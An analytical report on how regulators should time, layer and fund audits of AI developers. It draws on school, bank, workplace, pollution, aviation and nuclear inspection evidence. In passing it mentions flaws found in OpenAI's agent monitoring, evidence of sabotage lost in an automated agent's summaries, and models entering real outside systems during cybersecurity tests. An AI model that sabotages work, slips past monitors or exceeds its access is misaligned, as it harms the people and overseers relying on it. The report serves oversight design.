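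A stricter standard for "outstanding" also doesn't easily explain why some schools fell two or three grades. Among the formerly exempt primary schools inspected in 2021/22, 21% received one of the two lowest grades, compared with 10% of all primary schools at their most recent inspection. For secondary schools, the figures were 21% and 20%. Ofsted warns that these figures aren't directly comparable, partly because many of the other schools' grades came from earlier years. But an eight-year exemption is hard to defend if the exempt secondary schools were about as likely to be weak as any others.

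The risk assessments didn't make up for the missing visits. Ofsted had assessed the 371 schools many times without finding enough cause for concern to inspect them. If the assessments had worked well, these schools should have done far better than the ones Ofsted did choose to inspect. Yet 17% of them kept the outstanding grade in 2021/22, almost the same as the 16% Ofsted reported for the outstanding schools it inspected in 2018/19. The comparison is rough, because the framework changed in between and the earlier figure varied from year to year. Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 August 2018* (2018) shows that 67% declined that year, so about a third kept the grade. Even so, the comparison gives little support to the idea that a regulator can monitor trusted organisations through risk assessments alone.

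The new grades were informative. Inspectors in 2021/22 had no recent exam results to use, because the government had cancelled exams for two years. When the 2022 results came out, FFT Education Datalab found that 22 of the 26 secondary schools that had kept the top grade scored at least 0.5 on Progress 8. Progress 8 compares pupils' results with those of pupils across the country who started secondary school at a similar level, and 0.5 means roughly half a grade better in each subject. Whatever had happened to the schools, the old grades had become a poor guide to them, and parents had been choosing schools by those grades for years. An AI regulator could avoid this by giving every rating an expiry date, after which the company returns to the standard amount of auditing until someone examines it again.

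### Banks with fewer examinations

Researchers can measure the effects on banks more cleanly, because loans go bad whether or not an examiner visits. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the size limit for the 18-month examination cycle, which was $250 million in assets until 2006 and $500 million afterwards. They studied only banks that met all the other conditions for the longer cycle, so every bank in the sample had a good rating. Banks just below the limit went about 98 days longer between examinations than banks just above it. Because the limit moved, they could also separate its effect from that of anything else that changes when a bank reaches one of those sizes.

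When examinations were 100 days closer together, the share of loans in serious arrears fell by 0.64 percentage points, against an average of about 1%. Return on equity, a measure of profit, rose by 1.68 points, against an average of about 12%. The banks earned about the same interest on their lending, so the extra profit probably came from avoiding bad loans. A simple comparison of often-examined and rarely examined banks shows almost no effect, because regulators visit risky banks more often. A regulator that judged its inspections this way would underestimate their effect.

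The estimate is surprisingly large for a difference of three months. A discussant of an earlier draft wondered, in *Discussion of “The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance”*, why bankers complain so much about examinations that improve their performance. Bankers may not notice the losses that examinations prevent, or the true effect may be smaller than estimated. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* offers some support for the direction of the result. It found that banks receiving more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and were less volatile, without growing more slowly or earning less.

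A much larger cut in supervision happened by accident in 1983, when the office that supervised savings and loan associations, or "thrifts", in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Thrifts took deposits and traditionally made home loans. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they had to watch nearly 500 thrifts.

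*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) compared federally chartered thrifts in the region with thrifts elsewhere that had to follow the same rules. Before the move, risky property investments made up about 7.5% of assets at the region's thrifts. Afterwards, that share rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at other thrifts, and the difference exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Early in 1986, other districts agreed to lend the region 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the extra risk-taking stopped. The local economy is an unlikely explanation, because commercial banks in the region, which had different supervisors, did not show a similar pattern.

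The regulator also became slower to act. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) reports that the lack of oversight made thrifts more likely to fail and their failures more expensive, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer.

The thrifts are an imperfect comparison for a trusted company because they hadn't earned lighter supervision by being well run. Many also had very little of their owners' money at stake by the mid-1980s, so the owners could gain far more from a risky loan that was repaid than they would lose if it wasn't. A profitable AI developer with a strong safety record might respond quite differently to lighter supervision than one that was running out of money. The banks in Rezende and Wu's study are a closer match, since they had good ratings and still got more careful when examiners came more often.

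### Random inspections in California and India

Two field studies of inspections seem to disagree about whether extra visits help. In the first, California's workplace safety regulator inspected randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

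The regulator chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list from which it had drawn them, so they had to construct the comparison group themselves. For this reason, a US Department of Labor review of the study rated its evidence for cause and effect as moderate.

The same researchers then studied a federal programme that provided a proper control group. Between 2001 and 2010, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces. Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, reports that injuries causing days off work fell by 3% at the workplaces chosen for inspection, or 4% at those inspected. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). It also understates the effect of inspections, because about a quarter of the workplaces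 that weren't chosen in a given year had an inspection within the next three.

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $1,400 for each serious injury it prevented. It could have prevented up to twice as many by sending inspectors where they were likely to prevent the most injuries.

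The second study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's environmental regulator doubled the rate of inspections at one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more than before. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on those the regulator chose, because the regulator was already concentrating on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

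The two results are compatible. In California and in the OSHA lottery, every workplace in the draw was already in a dangerous group, so even a random visit was likely to reach somewhere with hazards to fix. In Gujarat, many of the extra visits went to plants with little to correct. A regulator can therefore visit some organisations rarely with little harm, as long as it knows which ones. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator's choices were much better than chance but its information about pollution was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

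The threefold difference also allows a rough estimate of how much good a regulator gives up by making some visits at random to check its targeting. Suppose a regulator makes 100 visits a year, and each targeted visit does three units of good while each random visit does one. If all 100 are targeted, they do 300 units of good. If 20 are random, the total is 260, about 13% less. In exchange, each of those 20 visits could reveal a bad plant that the regulator had thought was clean. This assumes that every targeted visit is equally useful. If the last few are less useful than the first, the loss is smaller than 13%.

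All six signatories of the White House accord build systems that could do serious harm, and nobody yet has a long record of those systems' faults. The signatories are therefore more like the workplaces in the OSHA lottery than the quiet plants in Gujarat. An extra audit of any of them is likely to find something worth fixing, at least for the next few years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also check less by letting a company approve its own work. Under a scheme that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected employees to decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design met the rules. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. Early in the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

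The work the FAA handed over included approving MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor, and false readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

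Much of the important information about MCAS never reached the FAA staff who needed it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight test staff knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training did not. The US House transportation committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the simulator result.

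The committee also obtained minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. Any scheme that gives novel items more scrutiny, as the CAA's table does, is vulnerable to this because the regulator often depends on the company's description to decide whether something is novel.

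The employees who acted for the FAA could have passed on some of this information, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial.

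In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It allowed delegation to continue, but manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the pilots, and about later changes to it. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and assign them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with these employees' work can face civil penalties. For critical design features, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the decision on whether the design complies.

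The act also created an expert panel, which reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees. This modest result after three years suggests that notification duties may be easier to enforce than independence inside a company.

We can't tell from a single disaster whether delegation makes aircraft less safe on average, because many delegated approvals involve familiar parts that work well, and investigators have much less reason to study those. But the case shows how lighter checking can go wrong even if the regulator's original decision was reasonable. MCAS was a limited function at first, and not everyone deciding how closely to examine it found out when it became powerful. An AI developer could create the same problem by giving an agent permission to change production systems after a regulator had classified its monitoring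 as routine.

### Worse companies or outdated ratings

When a regulator checks an organisation less, the organisation may start to behave worse. The thrifts are the clearest example. Their lending became riskier when their supervisors left, and the extra risk-taking stopped when other supervisors arrived. The remedy is to restore some of the checking or make the organisation lose more if it gets caught.

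Alternatively, the organisation may change no more than it would have anyway, while the regulator's knowledge of it goes out of date. Suppose 5% of top-rated schools stop deserving the grade each year for reasons unrelated to inspection, such as a good headteacher retiring. After 13 years, 51% (0.95^13) would still deserve it. With a yearly loss of just under 13%, only 17% would, the same share of the 371 schools that kept the grade. Even without the new framework, then, inspectors could have downgraded 83% of the schools after a policy that harmed none of them. Pupils would still have suffered if an earlier inspection would have led someone to fix the problems. The MCAS case is mostly an example of this too, although Boeing's silence made the FAA's knowledge worse than time alone would have.

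It is easier for a regulator to update outdated knowledge of a company than to repair a company that has got worse. The regulator can require companies to report important changes, and can make short visits to check that they do. If 5% of the remaining correct ratings became wrong each year, a visit every three years would find about 14% of ratings wrong, compared with 49% after 13 years.

Lighter checking may also have no effect on the organisation or the accuracy of its rating. This is probably true of many of the cleaner plants in Gujarat, and there the regulator should keep the saving. But a regulator that has stopped visiting will have no new findings in any of these cases, so it cannot tell which one applies.

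To find out whether lighter checking makes companies worse or only leaves the regulator less informed, the regulator could assign similar companies at random to the old audit schedule or the new, lighter one, then examine all of them equally thoroughly after a year or two. If the lightly checked companies have more faults, the lighter schedule probably made them worse. If both groups have changed by the same amount, but the regulator's ratings are wrong more often for the lightly checked group, then the lighter schedule has only reduced what the regulator knows.

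Six AI developers are too few for this experiment, but each has many separate controls. A regulator could take 40 controls at one company, keep 20 on the old schedule and check the other 20 half as often, without telling the company which are which. The test would probably understate the harm from lighter checking, because the company would gradually work out some of the assignments from the visits, and one internal team may look after controls in both groups. Clearly more faults in the less-checked group would therefore be a good reason to return all 40 controls to the old schedule.

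## When do overlapping checks add safety?

If a developer's internal team and an outside auditor each miss 10% of serious faults, both will miss the same fault only 1% of the time, provided they miss faults independently. This means that a fault the internal team overlooked is no harder than average for the auditor to find. The share missed by both is higher if they tend to overlook the same faults, which can happen when they use the same benchmark, read the same incomplete logs or share a mistaken idea of how models fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail together.

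### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two checks each miss 100 out of 1,000 faults, and a fifth of each check's misses come from a cause that affects both. Both checks miss the same 20 faults because of that cause. Each check also misses 80 others for unrelated reasons, and the other check happens to miss about 6 of those too. About 26 faults, or 2.6%, therefore get past both checks, compared with 10 if their misses were independent.

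More generally, suppose n checks each miss a share m of faults, and a share s of those misses has a common cause. Then

joint misses ≈ s × m + ((1 − s) × m)ⁿ

Adding checks shrinks only the second term. A third check of the same kind lowers the total from 2.6% to about 2.1%, and further checks cannot bring it below 2%.

| Number of checks, each missing 10% | No shared misses | A fifth shared | Half shared |
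|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

Two checks that shared a tenth of their misses would jointly miss 1.8%, less than any number of checks that share a fifth. A regulator with money for a third audit might therefore do better to spend it on making the second audit differ more from the first.

Shared misses also affect the financial auditors' formula, because detection risk covers only the faults that the company's controls missed. In the example with a fifth shared, the auditor misses 10% of all faults but 26% of those that get past the company. Someone who tested the auditor on ordinary faults and put 10% into the formula would underestimate audit risk by more than half.

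### Separate teams, similar mistakes

The obvious way to make checks independent is to have separate people do them. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and taking the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million simulated inputs.

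The individual programs were very reliable, failing on an average of 700 inputs in a million, and six of them never failed. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that groups of three programs failed on an average of 40 inputs in a million. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 1.5 in a million (3 × 0.0007²). Voting therefore reduced failures about 17-fold, which is well worth having, but with independent failures the reduction would have been more than 400-fold.

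Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Certain inputs caused several programs to fail through different faults.

Critics, mostly from a group at UCLA, argued that stricter development methods would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had never tested for independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used development methods close to UCLA's and also found that failures weren't independent. In that study, voting among three versions cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, while independent failures would have brought it down to roughly 0.01%. The amount by which shared mistakes reduce the benefit of redundancy can evidently vary a lot.

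Extra testing doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a study of eight program versions, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made versions fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. An auditor who writes new tests for an AI model may likewise overlook the same cases as the developer, even without speaking to the developer's staff.

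It is also hard to prove that two checks are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can establish independence for systems that must almost never fail. Even to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of faults get past both a developer and its auditor, a regulator would have to plant about 300 faults and see each one caught by at least one of them. Few will manage that, so regulators should assume some overlap by default.

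### When both sides use language models

Developers and auditors can now use language models to read transcripts and logs, as the Hugging Face investigators did. If both use similar models, they may make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong answers per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

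Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models came from the same company. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. Using a reviewing model from a different company therefore gives an auditor only limited protection against shared errors.

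Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers correct when it would have given the same ones. An auditor who used a developer's model to grade that developer's safety tests would risk the same bias.

AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' blind spots overlap.

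How an auditor combines several models' judgments also affects how much safety they add. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. An auditor reviewing transcripts can have a person read any transcript that at least one model flags, much as Bowman found the evidence of sabotage that Anthropic's automated agent had lost in its summaries. This produces more false alarms, and some of the lone correct answers in the legal test were presumably lucky guesses, but a majority vote would also discard useful warnings that only a minority of models raised.

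These studies make it unwise to count a second AI reviewer as a second independent check, although none of them measured how often models miss the same safety fault.

### When extra layers backfire

In the cases discussed so far, an extra check has at worst added very little safety. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding them could reduce security. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) became the best-known argument against simply adding layers of protection.

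Sagan argues that an extra component can add a new way for the whole system to fail. A plane with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys it. Hiring more guards raises the chance that one of them is working for terrorists. For an AI developer, each outside team with access to an unreleased model is another possible route for theft. If five teams each had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5%.

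People may also do less when they think someone else is doing the job. In 1994, two US fighter pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) recounts that the second pilot was meant to confirm the helicopters' identity independently, but couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

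The four layers of the White House accord could fail if the external auditor assumes that the internal team tested for a danger, while the internal team leaves it to the auditor. A board committee that only reads their reports can't find a fault that is missing from both.

Sagan also worries about overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. For example, managers might approve a more dangerous model because three other groups are supposed to be checking it.

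*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates these effects on a computer. Adding guards could make security worse because insiders might infiltrate the force, and shirking increased the damage. Overcompensation alone didn't make the system backfire, but it left the system more exposed to an insider. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that the facility's ability to vet and supervise guards stays the same as it hires more. An organisation that also expanded its vetting might avoid the problem.

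### The case for redundancy

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed how much Sagan's result on shirking depends on one assumption. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards are 84% effective together, but six are useless because each one's effectiveness is zero.

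Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The group's effectiveness then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, five guards are 99% effective. Nobody had data to show which version was right, so Bunn proposed testing this with mock attacks on facilities with different numbers of guards.

A facility with enough guards can also require two people to be present for any critical task, so that no single insider can cause a catastrophe. An AI developer could apply the same rule to outside auditors who handle its most sensitive files.

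Bunn agreed with Sagan that hurried expansion can lower quality. After 2001, nuclear plants competed to recruit guards, and interviews with guards suggested that background checks and training had worsened at some sites. The accord creates a similar risk because all the companies must hire auditors by the same date and few people have the necessary skills.

Other critics questioned whether Sagan had described redundancy accurately. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) considered redundancy, as Sagan used the term, to have little relevance to protecting nuclear sites. Guards with different duties aren't backups for one another, and the same is true of an auditor who reads board minutes and one who attacks the model.

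Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes another's, from common-external-cause failures, in which something outside damages both. An auditor who repeats an error from the internal team's report is an example of a cascading failure, and could prevent it by not reading the report first. If both teams rely on the same faulty public benchmark, the cause is external, so one of them needs a different test; keeping their reports apart won't help.

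Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) conclude in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* that the value of an extra component depends on its cost and on how common shared-cause failures are. They call blanket criticism of redundancy misguided and would prefer that engineers work on the shared causes. The arithmetic above supports them. A second check that shares half its misses with the first still cuts the share of missed faults from 10% to 5.3%, but a third check of the same kind barely lowers it further.

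### Britain's two-part rule for nuclear software

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, tells inspectors to look for two separate kinds of evidence about the computer systems that protect nuclear plants, such as those that shut down a reactor. The first is "production excellence", which means that the maker followed good design standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. The second is independent confidence-building, in which a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software, how the maker produced it and the maker's tests. Where practicable, this team should use different methods from the maker's.

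If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the maker's whole process is in doubt. Even if those faults are corrected, the plant's operator must re-examine the process for similar errors elsewhere. The independent team's checks must then be repeated to a sufficient extent on the corrected system.

Under ONR's approach, OpenAI would have to patch the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring, work out why its own staff had missed them, and look for others with the same cause. Outsiders would then test the monitoring again.

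Weaknesses in production call for compensating work that targets them. For example, a maker that tested one module poorly might analyse that module's code in detail. But the operator can't also count this work as independent confidence-building. The independent team may use the same broad technique only in a suitably different form, such as with a different analysis tool. Without this condition, the same work could be counted twice, first to fill a gap in the maker's evidence and then as outside confirmation.

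Strength in one leg can reduce what ONR expects from the other, "but both legs need to be sound". In the aviation and school schemes, by contrast, a good record could exempt a familiar part or a whole school from routine checking. A good maker probably produces fewer faults, but the regulator learns from the independent check whether a particular system is good.

ONR is also wary of treating several weak protections as one strong one. If three software systems each failed on one demand in ten, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together only once in a thousand demands. But if such systems haven't been through the two-part procedure, inspectors should normally accept a combined failure rate no better than about one in ten. Even for a single well-justified system, the best acceptable claim is one failure in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that with 99% confidence by testing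 alone takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. Where a plant needs two different systems for its most important safety functions and one is computer-based, the other should not be.

Nuclear regulators elsewhere have also agreed that several kinds of evidence are needed. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022) requires evidence about the quality of development, the product and the competence of the staff. It also applies these requirements to artificial intelligence in nuclear plants.

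The two-part rule is expensive, and applying it to every feature of a chatbot would be excessive. ONR itself asks for less where a system matters less to safety. An AI regulator could reserve the full rule for a few safeguards, such as those against biological weapons and model theft, and accept lighter evidence for the rest.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Two checks can also share a motive, even if their methods differ. If the company hires the auditor and can replace it next year, both have a reason to want a favourable result. In Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement at 473 of these plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

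The existing rules included several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the normal cost of taking and analysing the samples, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them all.

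The reports were as unreliable as one would expect at that price. Auditors reported that 93% of plants under the existing system met the legal limit for particles in smoke, and that 73% were just below it. Independent engineers took their own measurements and found that 59% of plants were over the limit.

The researchers chose about half of the 473 plants at random for a new system with four parts:

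- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings had matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

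Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction was about half as large.

The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when pay for accuracy began, so that change probably helped on its own. The other changes depend on one another. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, and a central fund doesn't prevent favouritism if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

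The most encouraging detail for overlapping checks is that the engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings. If they had only corrected the readings they checked, at least four-fifths of the false reports would have remained. The visits probably did much more than that, because they gave auditors a reason to measure honestly everywhere. Auditors had reason to take more care, rather than shirk, because the engineers' results counted for or against each of them individually.

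An AI regulator couldn't copy the scheme exactly. Engineers in Gujarat could remeasure the same pollutant at the same outlet with a standard method, whereas two competent teams may disagree about whether an AI model is deceptive. There are also few qualified auditors to assign among six companies. Finally, the Gujarat regulator could respond to an honest report by fining a plant or cutting off its electricity, but under the accord a developer could receive such a report and do nothing.

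An auditor can refuse payment from the developers it audits, as Transluce has chosen to do, but each developer still chooses its auditor. A nonprofit that wants to be invited back therefore has some reason to be lenient. A regulator could go further by funding audits through a levy on every developer, keeping a list of competent auditors without conflicts of interest, and choosing from it at random.

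### Arranging the checks

A second check should use different methods and data from the first, and be paid for by and report to different people, even if this makes it a little less accurate. Suppose the company's tests miss 10% of faults. If an auditor uses similar tests that also miss 10%, and half of those are faults the company missed too, the two checks together miss about 5%. If the auditor instead uses a cruder method that misses 30% of faults but is independent of the company's tests, together they miss only 3%. When the company relies on automated tests, for example, the auditor could have specialists attack the model by hand. The auditor should also collect some of the data itself and send its findings to the regulator and the company at the same time, so that the company's managers can't soften them first.

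Every major risk needs one named owner inside the company, who remains responsible however many others check it. The audit team should also name a lead for each risk. The lead should state in the report what the team tested, what it accepted from the company and what it didn't examine, and "not checked" has to be an acceptable answer. If the second pilot over Iraq had clearly said that he couldn't identify the helicopters, that would have shown that nobody had confirmed the first identification.

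Auditors and internal teams should share raw evidence such as transcripts, logs and failed test runs, because an auditor with less evidence will miss more. But each team should write down its conclusions before seeing the other's. If they then exchange findings on the same day, the auditor can't unconsciously follow the company's interpretation, and the regulator can use the differences between the two sets of findings to estimate how many faults each team misses.

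Two checks that rely on the same evidence can fail together. If two teams had studied only the records from OpenAI's monitor before METR and Redwood exposed its flaws, both could have concluded that nothing was wrong. The auditor therefore needs some evidence from another source, such as records taken directly from the computers the agents used.

Before paying for another check, a regulator should list the faults that got past all the existing ones and ask what would have caught them. If most of those faults involved missing logs, hiring another team to read the same logs would be a poor use of money, however skilled the team.

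## How does software differ from a physical hazard for an auditor?

A regulator has to decide how soon to repeat its checks. For much industrial equipment, engineers can calculate this from how fast the equipment wears out. Software doesn't wear out, so an AI regulator can't use the same calculation, although some of the reasoning behind it still applies.

### Timing the inspection of a pressure vessel

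A pressure vessel is a closed container, such as a reactor at an oil refinery, that holds gas or liquid under pressure. Its steel wall can corrode, and if the wall gets too thin the vessel may burst. Under the American Petroleum Institute's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code*, inspectors measure the wall at fixed points, return to the same points at later inspections, and calculate:

corrosion rate = thickness lost ÷ years between measurements

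remaining life = (current thickness − required thickness) ÷ corrosion rate

The next full inspection must normally take place within half the remaining life or ten years, whichever is sooner. If less than four years of life remain, the interval can be the whole remaining life, up to two years.

Suppose a vessel starts with a wall 20 mm thick and needs at least 14 mm to be safe.

| Year | Wall thickness | Recent corrosion rate | Remaining life | Next inspection within |
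|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.0 mm | 0.30 mm a year | 10 years | 5 years |
| 15 | 14.9 mm | 0.42 mm a year | 2.1 years | 2 years |

Setting the inspection interval at half the remaining life leaves a margin for error. If corrosion had doubled to 0.6 mm a year just after the inspection in year 10, the wall would have reached 14 mm in year 15, when the inspector was due back. In the example, corrosion sped up by less than that, and the inspector discovered the change in time to shorten the interval.

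The calculation works because engineers know how the vessel is likely to fail, and because the damage builds up slowly enough to measure. The past rate of damage also predicts the future rate fairly well while the vessel holds the same contents at similar temperatures and pressures. If the owner changes any of these, the code requires a new interval.

### Where the calculation fails

The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation*, guidance for medical device makers, explains why software needs different treatment. It traces the vast majority of software problems to mistakes in design and development. A fault is present from the start or introduced by a later change, and it can stay hidden for years until an unusual input makes the program run the faulty code. The program then fails without warning, and no earlier measurement could have shown the fault growing.

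A regulator usually learns less from repeating an audit of unchanged software than from reinspecting physical equipment. A vessel corrodes, so inspecting it again after five years is informative even if the inspector repeats the same checks. Repeating the same thorough test on an unchanged program, used in the same way, mostly produces the same result. A return visit is worth more if the auditor brings new tests, or if the system or its use has changed.

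A software fault also affects every identical copy of a program. Suppose an operator has 1,000 vessels, and each has a 1% chance of failing this year for its own reasons. About ten will fail, at different times, and the first failures are a warning about the rest. Now suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program, which has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. Probably no hospital has the fault, but if one does, all 1,000 do. An inspector can learn about the 1,000 vessels by examining 60 of them, but testing 60 identical copies of a program reveals no more than running the same tests on one.

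A vessel inspector can also be sure of examining the vessel in use, whereas an AI auditor may receive a different version of the system from the one people use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that ship with released models. That is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it doesn't show how the released product behaves.

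The opposite mismatch may be more dangerous. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the systems companies use internally often have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the public versions. Some are "helpful-only" models, designed to comply with any request. An internal research system might be able to edit experimental code or start training runs, which a public chatbot can't do. The company can also keep changing it without a release that would trigger an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to verify that the system they evaluate matches the one in use, including its configuration.

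Even a small edit to software can invalidate an auditor's earlier conclusion. The FDA warns that a minor change in one place can cause serious problems elsewhere in a program. After any change, it expects the developer to analyse the effect on the whole system and retest unchanged parts that might be vulnerable. An AI developer could make such a change by adding one sentence to a model's standing instructions. Outside auditors can't do a full review after every change. Transluce's review of OpenAI's evaluations is due to take six weeks, and a developer that changed something every week would make about six changes in that time.

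Auditors can also easily infer too much from a good operating record. Suppose an AI agent has completed 30,000 coding tasks without a serious failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on tasks like those is probably below one in 10,000. If the developer then lets the agent change production systems, the record is a poor guide to how often it will fail there. The vessel code deals with the same problem by resetting the interval when a vessel's service changes. A vessel's owner normally knows when that happens, but an AI developer may not, because users can put the system to new uses without telling anyone.

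An unchanged model can become less safe because attackers discover and share new ways around its safeguards. This decline somewhat resembles wear, but it has no steady rate that an auditor could measure and project. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

### What software makes easier

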